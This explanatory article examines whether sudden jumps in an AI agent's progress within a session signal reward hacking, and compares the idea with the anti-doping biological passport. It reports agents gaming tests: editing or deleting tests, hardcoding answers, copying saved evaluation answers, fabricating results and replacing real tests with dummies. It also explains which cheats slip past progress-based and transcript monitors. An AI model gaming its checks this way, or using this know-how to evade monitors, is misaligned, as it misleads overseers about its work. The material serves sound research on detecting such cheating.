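# Flagging Abrupt Success: Monitoring AI Agents by Their Progress Within a Session

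## What does it mean to flag abrupt success?

Flagging abrupt success is a way to watch AI agents for cheating. A monitor tracks how close an agent is to finishing its task. If the agent succeeds much sooner, or in a much bigger step, than the monitor predicted, the monitor sends the work to a reviewer. The method relies on the guess that honest solutions usually take a lot of intermediate work and that cheats often skip it. The guess is plausible, but honest work sometimes succeeds all at once too, and this causes most of the method's difficulty.

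An AI agent is a system that can plan, reason and use tools to carry out real tasks, according to the definition relayed in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chatbot replies to a question, whereas an agent told to "make this program pass its tests" opens files, edits code, runs the program, reads the output and tries again, often for hours with nobody watching. One continuous attempt, from instruction to final submission, is called a session, and the record of it is a trajectory. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a trajectory as a starting point followed by a series of steps. The starting point is the instruction and the state of the computer when the agent begins. Each step adds the agent's private reasoning, the command it types and the computer's output. At the end, a program called a verifier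 inspects what the agent has left behind and returns a score.

In coding tasks the score normally comes from tests, small programs that run the software and check its answers. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how these tasks are usually built. The task builders take a real bug fix from a public code repository, restore the code to a date before the fix, and give the agent the bug report. They then run tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing is only a proxy for a correct repair, so an agent can engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the way success is measured instead of doing the intended task. It can delete the tests, write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns canned answers, or make the program exit early with a success signal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) notes that proxies are also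 used outside coding, such as user ratings as a measure of helpful conversation.

### Five test runs

In a hypothetical session, a company asks an agent to fix a small program that converts times between time zones. The program fails most of its 40 tests.

| Test run | What the agent has just done | Tests passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the code, changed nothing | 2 of 40 |
| 2 | Corrected a misspelled function name | 3 of 40 |
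| 3 | Rewrote the routine that prints dates | 3 of 40 |
| 4 | Added handling for leap years | 5 of 40 |
| 5 | Made one more edit | 40 of 40 |

The number of passing tests is a progress measure, and a plot of it against the test runs is a progress curve. A baseline is a record of how such sessions usually go. A jump is a rise much larger or earlier than would be expected from the baseline, such as the climb from 5 to 40 passing tests.

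The last edit may have fixed a real bug. Perhaps 35 of the tests send their times through one shared function that ignored the plus or minus sign of the time-zone offset, and the agent corrected the faulty line. Or the agent may have changed the helper file that compares the program's answer with the right one, so that the comparison always succeeds. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Chinese model developer Qwen Team, lists similar shortcuts, in which agents alter the test configuration, the time limits or the selection of tests and leave the software as broken as before.

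The innocent explanation is plausible because many test failures can share one cause. In *BuildSheriff*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) traced every test failure in 200 broken builds of open-source Java projects to the code change behind it. A build is an automated run that compiles and tests a project, and each of these had at least two failing tests. In 157 of them, all the failures had a single cause. In one build of the bioformats project, 62 tests failed because a developer had closed an input stream at the wrong point in two functions, and one of these mistakes caused 56 of the failures. Moving that one line would have made 56 tests pass at once.

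The comparison is limited because Zhang and colleagues studied code that a recent change had broken, where sudden recovery is more likely than in a feature nobody has written yet. Most clusters were also small. In builds with several failures, the median was six failing tests for one type of failure and four for the other. So an honest agent could fix 35 tests at once, but that is well above the typical number.

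The progress curve consists of the same five numbers in both stories, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Any rule that uses only those numbers must flag both sessions or neither, wherever the threshold is set.

Final scores have the same defect. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows this with a sandbox where an agent must match orders to delivery records and can see a completion score. In three scripted sessions, the score was a perfect 1.0 although only half the orders were right. In the first, the agent worked through all six orders and made honest mistakes. In the second, it did three and marked all six complete. In the third, it did three and deleted the rest from the list. Undoing the suspected trick and recalculating the score separated the first session from the other two. The score stayed at 1.0 in the first session and dropped to 0.5 in the others.

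### What a monitor can examine

A monitor can read what the agent says and does, check whether the final result is sound, or follow how progress unfolded.

Reading the trajectory is the most direct method. Li and colleagues argue that only the trajectory, and never the score alone, can show whether an agent hacked its reward, because that depends on how the agent got the reward. But trajectories can be long. In their collection of 169 sessions with known hacks, the median session had 264 commands and over a million characters, and the median number of hacking commands was one. The trajectory may also leave out information a judge needs. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model on 40 trajectories, with the task description and the outcome but without the records of the machine that ran the tests. The model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest sessions, which is worse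 than chance. Other models have done far better on other collections, but this result shows that a transcript can record an attempted hack without showing whether it affected the score.

Restoring the original tests and rerunning them would settle the time-zone case in a minute. Checking the result works less well when the agent cheats but still produces working software, as it can by copying a repair that already exists in a public repository. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, of 731 sessions in which the model Claude Opus 4.8 Max attempted a standard set of repair tasks. The auditor, itself an AI model, judged that in 63% of the successful sessions the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Such copying may not be detectable from the finished code, but it might be from the session, where a complete repair would appear after little of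 the usual searching and failing.

Following progress also doesn't require reading the agent's reasoning, which outsiders often can't see. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI showed customers only summaries of it, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted it by default. Developers have fuller access, but what they can read may be growing less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", the chain of thought being the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI called the decline serious but added that the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Google DeepMind reported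 that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible. Written reasoning is still useful, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

Monitoring progress might also help catch unfamiliar kinds of cheating, a problem that computer security has long dealt with. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a 2012 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts two methods. Signature-based detection compares events with patterns of known attacks, and it works very well on those attacks but poorly on new ones. Anomaly-based detection builds a profile of normal activity and raises an alert when activity departs from it, so it can catch attacks that nobody has described, but it also raises false alarms. The guide gives the example of a monthly maintenance job that moves large files, which sets off an alert if it didn't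 run while the system was building its profile.

In Kezendirane's experiments, two simple rules caught every instance of the two known tricks. Kezendirane then scripted a trick that neither the rules nor the monitors' instructions mentioned, in which the agent pads its list with extra orders and completes them to raise the completed fraction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described the padding correctly but flagged none of it, in 5 sessions and then in 25 more. It did no better when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. A much smaller model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened.

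A progress monitor might not fill this gap for this particular trick, because padding probably raises the score one order at a time, in steps no larger than those of honest work. Anomaly detection catches unfamiliar cheats only if they are anomalous in whatever the monitor measures.

### Too large, too early, or without the work in between

"Abrupt" covers three different anomalies, and a session can show any one of them without the others.

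The first is a step that is too large. In the time-zone session, the agent gained one test, then none, then two, then 35. Judging 35 too large requires knowing the usual step size in similar tasks. The timing doesn't matter. An agent that stayed at 5 tests for three days and then jumped to 40 would still have taken too large a step, even if it jumped at about the hour when most agents finish.

The second form is success that comes too early. Suppose comparable honest sessions need about 60 test runs. An agent that starts with no tests passing and gains eight on each of five runs makes no unusually large jump, but it finishes implausibly soon. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, on the premise that exploiting a loophole is often easier than solving the problem. They cut a model's written reasoning short at successive points, force the model to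 answer, and record how soon the answer would earn the reward. They don't rely on the length of the reasoning, because a model that knew the answer from the start can still write pages of plausible working. Likewise, an agent may be able to succeed well before its session ends.

The last of the three anomalies is success without the usual intermediate work, which is the closest to what people usually mean by cheating. The curve may look ordinary, but the agent has skipped some action that honest solutions nearly always contain, such as opening the file with the fault in it or reproducing the failure before repairing it. This also happens outside coding. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for an agent that completes a customer's request by, for instance, bypassing an authorization step, and gets the same score as an agent that followed the procedure. To notice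 such an omission, a monitor needs the log of actions as well as the curve, and some idea of which steps are necessary, which makes it the hardest of the three monitors to build.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Flagging a session means sending it for review, not concluding that the agent misbehaved. Five numbers measure the quality of a monitor's flags, and one of Kezendirane's tests gives small values for all of them. In that test, Gemini judged 58 sessions, of which 14 were sessions where the agent had tried a known trick and 44 were honest, most of them honest failures.

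- The base rate is the share of all sessions that involve misbehavior: 14 of 58, or 24%.
- The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving sessions that the monitor flags: 9 of 14, or 64%.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest sessions that it flags: 1 of 44, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged sessions that involve misbehavior: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a random misbehaving session a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, with 0.5 for pure chance: here 0.80, measured against the 29 honest failures whose scores overstated their real progress.

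These values are rough because only 14 sessions involved cheating, and the 95% interval for the AUC is 0.66 to 0.93. The precision also depends heavily on the base rate of one in four, and would be much lower where cheating is rare.

### The claim under test

The case for flagging abrupt success does not require that jumps prove cheating. It requires that a jump be a good reason to look, and how good a reason depends on how much commoner jumps are among cheats than among honest sessions:

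$$\text{odds of cheating after a jump} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{cheating})}{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{honest})}$$

As an invented example, suppose 60 of every 100 cheating sessions contain a jump and 20 of every 100 honest ones do. The fraction is 60/20, or 3, so seeing a jump triples the odds that the agent cheated. If 60 of every 100 honest sessions also contained a jump, the fraction would be 1 and seeing a jump would not change the odds.

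The comparison depends on which honest sessions are included, because many of them fail, and a session stuck at 5 tests never jumps to 40. Suppose that only 50 of the 100 honest sessions succeed, including all 20 with jumps, and that every cheating session reaches a full score. Among successful sessions, 60% of the cheating ones and 40% of the honest ones then have jumps, a ratio of 1.5 rather than 3. The other factor of two came from the difference in success rates, which is already visible in the final scores.

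The numerator is also uncertain, because an agent can cheat without a jump. If it writes canned answers for one test at a time, its count of passing tests rises gradually, from 5 to 6 to 7. Neither probability follows from the definition of reward hacking, so both have to come from counting jumps in sessions already known to be honest or dishonest.

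## Does sudden success separate cheating from honest work?

Sudden success separates cheating from honest work on some tasks, but nobody seems to have measured how well. Researchers have documented cheats that raised a score far above anything honest agents achieved, and others that barely changed it. Honest agents' scores also jump, and under some scoring rules every honest success is a jump.

### The likelihood ratio

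The fraction in the odds formula above is called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a jump in a cheating session divided by its probability in an honest one. The probability that a session with a jump involved cheating also depends on the odds before the jump, which can differ a lot between agents. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had nine AI models attempt 20 software projects that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, and audited all 1,300 sessions for cheating. GPT-5.5 submitted work containing a deliberate way around the tests in 26% of its sessions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. If a jump has a likelihood ratio of 3, it changes the odds of cheating in a GPT-5.5 session from 26:74 to 78:74, which raises the probability from 26% to 51%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the probability rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

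The share of cheating sessions that contain a jump can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of honest sessions that contain one. If 40% of honest sessions contain a jump, the ratio is at most 2.5, even if every cheating session contains one. If only 1% of honest sessions do, the ratio can reach 60 even though 40% of cheating sessions contain no jump and the monitor misses them. A monitor's designer therefore needs to know how often honest agents jump even more than how often cheating agents do. But most of the evidence is about cheating, because researchers tend to audit the sessions that look suspicious.

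### Cheats that jump

Some of the largest recorded jumps come from tasks where the goal is to make a program faster. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve working but deliberately slow C programs to seven combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that lets a model use tools. Each result was scored by its speedup, the old running time divided by the new one. After the first round, a few speedups, recorded as 107.9, 110 and 492.8, were so far above every verified result that the researchers read the trajectories to find out how the agents had got them. The largest verified speedup in the study was about 23.5.

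In one representative case, the agent studied how the test program exercised the code, found regularities in the test, and rewrote the code to exploit them. Cui and colleagues then added rules to the tasks to prevent such tricks. For example, a dictionary lookup must return a value that the program stored, not one computed from the key, and a loop over a list must visit the elements one by one. When agents repeated six of the affected tasks under stricter rules, the valid speedups ranged from 1.0 to 13.1.

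Those three values show that cheating can produce enormous jumps, but not how often it does, because the size of the numbers prompted the audit. An agent that used a similar trick to get a speedup of 8 would have been much more likely to pass as honest. Cui and colleagues also compared final results rather than following the speedup through each session, so "jump" here means a result far above what other sessions achieved.

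Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, estimated how much a shortcut raises a score by comparing scores with and without it. In the five cases that allowed a fair comparison, the difference was between 0.447 and 1.00. The 1.00 came from a faulty grader that gave full credit to an empty submission. In another case, the task was to infer from data which variables cause which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, and considering only earlier variables as possible causes raised a method's score from 0.018 to 0.639.

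Shao and colleagues also describe a timing test that used the same inputs for its warm-up and measurement. The agent stored the answers during the warm-up, so the test timed a lookup of about 0.009 milliseconds instead of the algorithm. Storing results is good programming practice, and nothing in the submitted code would look odd to someone who didn't know how the test worked. A reviewer who knew how long the algorithm should take might find the measured time odd.

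### Scores that honest work can't reach

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes agents that jumped to exactly 100%. The agents reviewed contracts and company policies, and in early runs they could read files on their machine. Those files included saved results of earlier evaluations, with the expected answers. The agents found these results and copied the answers. On six sets of test cases, every such run scored 100%. After Wahi removed the saved files and the agents' access to files, the scores fell to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

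| Test set | Cases | With the answers available | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

The gap is very large on the first test set and very small on the last. With nine cases, 88.9% means eight correct, so the cheating run beat the clean one by one case. Wahi found that repeating an unchanged run typically moved the result by at most one case, so a gap of this size could be chance. Honest improvement can be just as large. On a set of 100 contracts, one round of automatic prompt revision raised the score by 11.1 points on the cases used for revision and by 10.5 points on cases held back. The gap on the nine-case set was also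 11.1 points, so a monitor that used only the size of the rise would have had no good basis for flagging the cheating run there.

A mistake in the contract analysis set exposed the copying. One of its 47 cases required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract supports that answer, yet the cheating runs gave it. Wahi now plants such cases and calls them canaries. An honest agent can't score 100% on a set that contains a canary, so a perfect score is a reason to investigate, however small the last step was. The method fails if an agent recognizes the canary and deliberately gets it wrong, which Wahi had not observed.

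*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to programming. It changes existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the specification, for example by altering one expected value. A correct program then fails a test, so an agent that passes every test has almost certainly cheated. Frontier models often passed, and stronger models generally cheated more. According to the summary in *Truthgate* (2026), the models edited the tests, wrote code for particular test inputs, kept hidden records between calls, or redefined what it means for two values to be equal.

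Later studies have built on this design. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions from six frontier models, all on tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses its own set of 20 small Python tasks, such as converting Roman numerals. Each task has four tests that agree with the specification and one that contradicts it, so an agent that follows the specification passes only four.

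For the cheating agent in those Python tasks, the incriminating step is the one from four tests to five. It is the smallest step the measure allows, and in an ordinary task it would mean nothing. Here it is close to conclusive because honest agents practically never take it. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is nearly zero, which makes the ratio enormous. (It isn't exactly zero, since a program with an honest bug could conceivably produce the wrong value that the test expects.)

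A pass on an impossible task is evidence of cheating only if the altered tests work as intended. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts every such pass as a hack, but only after discarding tasks whose altered test files were broken, for instance because they no longer compiled. In the part of *ImpossibleBench* built from real bug reports, this removed 54 of 348 tasks with a changed value and 66 of 348 with a contradictory test, about a sixth of the total. Anyone who plants impossible tests in a real project should therefore check them first.

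### Cheats that leave the curve alone

Whether cheating produces a jump in progress depends on the kind of cheating. Li and colleagues divided the hacks in their collection of AI research sessions into eight categories. They did not measure progress curves, so the last column below is an inference from how each example works.

| Kind of hack | Example from Li and colleagues | Likely effect on the curve |
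|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Write fake result files with a perfect score | Large jump, unless the agent picks a modest number |
| Grader hijack | Make the grader keep the best random seed instead of the average | Small rise; other changes to a grader could give full marks |
| Label leakage | Add the test set to the training data, repeated up to ten times | Large rise at the next evaluation |
| Omission | Report the best saved version of a model instead of the required final one | Small rise |
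| Synthetic substitution | Use a smaller evaluation model and a rewritten metric | Unpredictable, because the scale itself changes |
| Skip the work | Present saved predictions from older methods as a new method | Ordinary score, but very early |
| Overfitting | Force predictions to match the known mix of classes in the test set | Small or moderate rise |
| Measurement exploit | Return dummy text during a speed test | Moderate rise, from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second |

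Choosing the best random seed is a form of cheating that may raise the score only slightly. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training, so the same method scores slightly differently with different seeds. Suppose a method scores 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five seeds will on average be about 0.6 points above the mean (1.16 standard deviations), and even the best of 100 will be only about 1.25 points above it. An honest adjustment to the training settings could easily raise the score by as much.

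The 47% gain in the last row's speed test looks large if one knows that the system was returning dummy text. But in the study by Cui and colleagues, each agent's typical verified speedup was between 3.1 and 9.9 times. Their programs were deliberately slow and the comparison is loose, but 47% would look small against a baseline built on similar tasks.

In an even smaller example from Wahi, a model revising the instructions of an AI judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output, so it filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own scores. The system promoted the new instructions as an improvement. Wahi classifies this as a fault in the evaluation software rather than reward hacking, but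 a monitor of abrupt success would miss it either way.

The overall probability that a cheat jumps is an average over such kinds:

$$P(\text{jump} \mid \text{cheating}) = \sum_k P(\text{kind } k \mid \text{cheating}) \times P(\text{jump} \mid \text{kind } k)$$

The answer depends on which cheats agents choose, and that choice probably varies with the model, the task and the instructions. Li and colleagues found that when the instructions prohibited reward hacking, agents rarely hacked and used only a few types of hack, such as fabricating results and hand-picking seeds. Fabrication would often produce a jump, but seed-picking rarely would.

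Their collection can't supply the missing frequencies directly. In 128 of its 169 trajectories, a language model inserted the hacking commands into a real session and changed only the outputs that those commands would have affected. A progress curve computed from such a session would partly reflect the language model's prediction of how the score should change. The other 41 hacks occurred naturally, but that is a small number to divide among eight categories.

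Whether a hack causes a sudden jump in the score depends on its timing as well as its kind. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an exploit can be present from the beginning, in which case there may be no earlier, lower score to compare with. An exploit can also come too late to raise the score. If an honest repair already passes all 40 tests and the agent then adds code that recognizes the test inputs, the number of passing tests can't increase.

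In one of the sessions that Desai and colleagues audited, an agent was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. It did substantial honest work until around step 1,505, when it decided to replace the component that should have checked whether programs were valid. The new component would instead look up which programs the tests expected it to reject. In such a session, most of the curve comes from honest work, and the exploit adds only passes on the tests that were still failing.

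Many attempted cheats also fail. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) reports exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 sessions on long engineering tasks. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, and only eight of the attempts earned anything. Some agents were supposed to write programs that reconstruct mechanical parts but returned stored public models instead, and they scored little above the starting point. The final scores would therefore reveal very few of these attempts.

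The score that an agent sees while it works may behave differently. In one of these tasks, Gemini 4 Argon wrote special fast routines for the practice programs, but the routines failed on the hidden programs. A monitor that followed the practice score might have registered a jump. But good agents max out practice scores. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that every frontier agent saturated the visible tests while reward hacking persisted. Finding the hacking required comparing results on the visible tests with results on hidden tests that combine the same features in realistic use.

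### Honest work that jumps

Under all-or-nothing scoring, every success is a jump. In one *SWE-Marathon* project, the agent had to write a C compiler. One session ended with 778 of 780 visible tests passing and a reward of 0. If the agent had fixed the last two and passed the hidden tests, the reward would have jumped from 0 to 1 after hours of steady work. If the monitor uses this reward to measure progress, honest and dishonest successes all show a jump, so the likelihood ratio among successes is exactly 1.

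Scores that look continuous can contain the same trap. In another project the agents had to move a robot-control model from one software library, JAX, to another, PyTorch, and then make it fast. The score was

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{I}[\text{correct}] \times \exp\left(1 - \frac{\text{new latency}}{\text{baseline latency}}\right)$$

where the first factor is 1 if the new version gives the right results and 0 otherwise, and latency is the time the model takes to respond. An agent can spend most of the session on a version that is nearly right and score nothing. When it fixes the last discrepancy, the score leaps to 1 if the new version is as fast as the baseline.

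The optimization that follows can also be abrupt. Desai and colleagues report that in their best session on this task, GPT-5.5 cut the latency from 65.88 to 6.08 milliseconds. The agent first made several improvements, such as processing images in batches, but the main gain came from CUDA graph replay. Normally the processor sends a graphics chip one small instruction after another, and the chip may spend much of its time waiting. With a CUDA graph, the program records the whole sequence once and then starts it with a single command. This removes most of the waiting without changing the arithmetic, and the output still passed verification.

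A monitor that tracked latency could well have flagged this session, and a reviewer would have found a legitimate technique. A monitor that checked for missing intermediate work would have been less likely to flag it, since the logs show the agent making other improvements first. Comparing the session with other agents' results wouldn't have helped much. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also tried CUDA graph replay on this task, but none of Claude's ten sessions succeeded, and Gemini's only successful session reduced latency from 46.11 to 29.35 milliseconds.

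Honest results vary just as widely in *PERFOPT-Bench*. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved a verified speedup of 23.5 on a text-processing program, the best honest result in the study, but only 1.04 on the same program in a different agent framework. The higher speedup would have looked very implausible against a baseline built from the second setup.

Bug repair is prone to sudden jumps in passing tests because one fix can resolve many failures. In most of the broken Java builds that Zhang and colleagues examined, all the test failures had one cause. Jumps should be less common when an agent builds something new, although an agent that writes for an hour before its first successful compilation will also go from no passing tests to many.

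Looking up a known method is harder to classify. One task that Shao and colleagues audited asks for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best known network for that task has 60 comparisons and is public. The agent wrote it down, with no sign in the trajectory that it had searched for it, and got full marks. Shao and colleagues consider this score misleading because the benchmark was meant to test whether the agent could find such a network. An employer who only needed the network would be happy with the same answer. The jump in score is the same in both situations, and whether it counts as honest work depends on what the instructions allowed.

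Access to published methods doesn't always produce such jumps. Cole and colleagues allowed agents to use public methods and gave some of them a searchable copy of web pages. Searching changed the average result by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is indistinguishable from no change. When they told two models to research earlier work before writing any code, the models did so in 79 of 80 sessions, but their scores didn't improve. The tasks had to require substantial engineering beyond published work, so there was no complete answer to find. Sudden success through retrieval is mainly a problem when a complete answer exists.

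People also solve some problems all at once. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, compared algebra problems with classic insight problems, which seem impossible until one sees them the right way. In a well-known example, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to say when the lake was half covered. The answer is day 59, which is obvious once one works backwards. Participants repeatedly rated how "warm" they were, meaning how close to the solution they felt, as they worked. Their ratings tended to rise steadily on algebra problems, but on insight problems they stayed low until just before the answer came.

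Warmth is a progress measure in the sense used here, and on insight problems it gave almost no warning of honest success. But warmth is only a feeling, and participants may have been making progress they couldn't sense. Not every later experiment has found the difference in warmth. The comparison with AI agents is therefore suggestive at best. Still, it shows that a flat curve followed by a sudden solution can happen without cheating, and that the type of problem may matter more than the solver's honesty.

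The same doubts apply to success that comes too early, because competent honest agents also finish quickly. Desai and colleagues found that sessions with attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as honest sessions on the same project. But on the JAX project, where the audit found no successful cheats, the sessions that passed used a median of 2.2 million tokens, about a quarter of the 9.0 million median for sessions that failed. At least on this project, the gap in token use between cheating and honest sessions would be smaller if the comparison included only honest sessions that succeeded.

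### Where a jump is informative

No known study counts jumps in both honest and cheating sessions, so the likelihood ratio remains unmeasured. The closest evidence is an audit practice described in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a paper on a model built for office-style agent work. The model's developers treat unusually high reward for little work as one sign of reward hacking. Their latest audit confirmed four hacks in 4,352 trajectories. At that base rate, even a signal with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the probability of cheating to only about 8%.

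Measuring the ratio looks feasible. Desai and colleagues released their trajectories with a label for each session, and 132 of the sessions contain a submitted exploit. None of those exploits earned a reward, so a researcher would have to reconstruct the progress curves from the visible tests that agents ran. If the counts matched the invented example above, with 60 jumps in 100 cheating sessions and 20 in 100 honest ones, the estimated ratio of 3 would have a 95% interval from about 2.0 to 4.6. That would be precise enough to show that jumps are more common in cheating sessions, but not to set a threshold with much confidence.

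Researchers would have to compare cheating and honest sessions task by task. Desai and colleagues closely analyzed 526 failed sessions and attributed 81 to reward hacking, and 44 of those came from two of the ten projects covered. All four hacks in the *Occamy-1.0* audit came from repeated attempts at a single task. If progress on the tasks that attract cheating tends to jump even when agents work honestly, pooling all tasks would wrongly attribute those jumps to cheating.

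Averages can also hide sudden jumps in individual sessions. On two of their tasks, Cole and colleagues found that the average score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a session and by 2 in the last. This doesn't mean that a late jump must be suspicious. If each of 100 honest agents made one large leap at a random moment, their average curve would be a smooth slope that no individual session resembled, so a baseline has to describe how scores change within single sessions.

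No one has yet counted how often sudden success comes from cheating, so the evidence better supports a judgment about which tasks make a jump informative than a numerical estimate. A jump is weak evidence of cheating in bug repair, under all-or-nothing scoring, or where the agent can look up a complete solution. It should be much stronger evidence when the agent is building a large system whose tests cover many separate parts, because one honest edit is unlikely to complete them all. One of the *SWE-Marathon* projects asks for a rewrite of Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers, whose reference version has about 216,000 lines. To pass, at least 3,000 tests must succeed and none may fail, so passing after only a little work would be very strong evidence of cheating. After some 25 steps, one agent concluded that the honest job was infeasible and arranged to empty the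 real tests and insert 3,005 dummy ones.

A known upper limit on honest performance helps too, whether it comes from a canary, a contradictory test or the physics of a chip. But the limit has to be real. Cole and colleagues set a ceiling for each task, and some of these are only estimates of what current technology allows. One of 112 attempts to design an electric aircraft reached the ceiling. A monitor that flagged every session at the ceiling would have flagged only the best design on that task.

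## How does anti-doping judge athletes against their own records?

Anti-doping agencies compare an athlete's blood readings with a range that adapts to the athlete's own earlier samples. If a reading falls outside the range, experts review the record and decide whether doping is the likely cause. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* (Krumm, Botrè and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 180 doping violations established this way since 2009. Researchers have tried similar methods on race results, which are much easier to collect than blood, but unusual results have so far been a poor indicator of doping.

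### From fixed limits to personal ones

Red blood cells carry oxygen to the muscles, so endurance athletes benefit from having more of them. Some inject erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce red cells. Others have blood drawn, store it and put it back before a race. Laboratories can detect injected EPO for only a few days, and an athlete's own blood contains nothing foreign to detect. Anti-doping agencies therefore look for the effects of these methods in ordinary blood measurements.

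Anti-doping authorities began with fixed limits. According to Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić (2024), in *Athlete biological passport*, a man could have at most 175 grams of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, per liter of blood, and red cells could make up at most 50% of his blood by volume. But about 3.9% of male non-athletes and 10.4% of elite male rowers naturally exceed 51%, so the volume limit would have flagged many rowers who hadn't doped. An athlete with naturally low values could also dope and still stay within the limits.

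In 2009 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) introduced the Athlete Biological Passport, an electronic record of an athlete's test results over the years. Its blood module relies mainly on two numbers. One is the hemoglobin concentration. The other, the OFF-score, combines hemoglobin with the percentage of reticulocytes, which are red cells newly released from the bone marrow:

$$\text{OFF-score} = \text{hemoglobin (g/L)} - 60\sqrt{\text{reticulocyte percentage}}$$

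When an athlete stops taking EPO or puts stored blood back, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones. Hemoglobin is high and reticulocytes are low, so the score is high. When an athlete gives blood, the bone marrow speeds up production and the score falls. A very high or very low score can be a sign of doping.

### The adaptive model

The passport's adaptive model predicts where a healthy, undoped athlete's next reading should fall. Masillo, Vyltanioti and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Computation of Copula-Based Multivariate Models with an Application to Doping Detection*, set out its equations, which in simplified form are

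$$\mu_i \sim N(\mu_0, \tau^2), \qquad y_{ij} \sim N(\mu_i, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the long-run average of athlete $i$. These averages vary around the population mean $\mu_0$ with standard deviation $\tau$. Each reading $y_{ij}$ varies around the athlete's own average with standard deviation $\sigma$, because of factors such as training, hydration and measurement error.

Before the first sample, the model has no information about the athlete's own average, so the range has to allow for both kinds of variation. After $n$ samples with an average of $\bar y$, the model expects the next reading to be near

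$$m_n = w_n\bar y + (1-w_n)\mu_0, \qquad w_n = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

and the range that should contain 99% of healthy readings, called the predictive interval, is

$$m_n \pm 2.576\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The second term under the root is the remaining uncertainty about the athlete's average, and it shrinks toward zero as samples accumulate. The first term does not shrink, so the range never becomes narrower than the athlete's normal fluctuations.

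To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose hemoglobin has a population mean of 148 g/L, with a standard deviation of 8 between people and 5 within one person. The table shows the range for an athlete whose samples average 150.

| Earlier samples | Weight on the athlete's own average | Expected reading | 99% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 148.0 | 124 to 172 |
| 1 | 72% | 149.4 | 133 to 166 |
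| 2 | 84% | 149.7 | 134 to 165 |
| 5 | 93% | 149.9 | 136 to 164 |
| 20 | 98% | 150.0 | 137 to 163 |

A reading of 168 would be acceptable as this athlete's first sample, because it is only 2.1 standard deviations above the population mean. After five samples, the same reading is 3.3 standard deviations above the value expected for this athlete. Only about one healthy reading in 1,200 would be that far from it in either direction.

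Personal limits also protect people with unusual blood. If the five samples had averaged 165, the range would run from about 150 to 178. A reading of 175 would be within that range, although it is above the range for a first sample, and a reading of 148, the population mean, would be too low.

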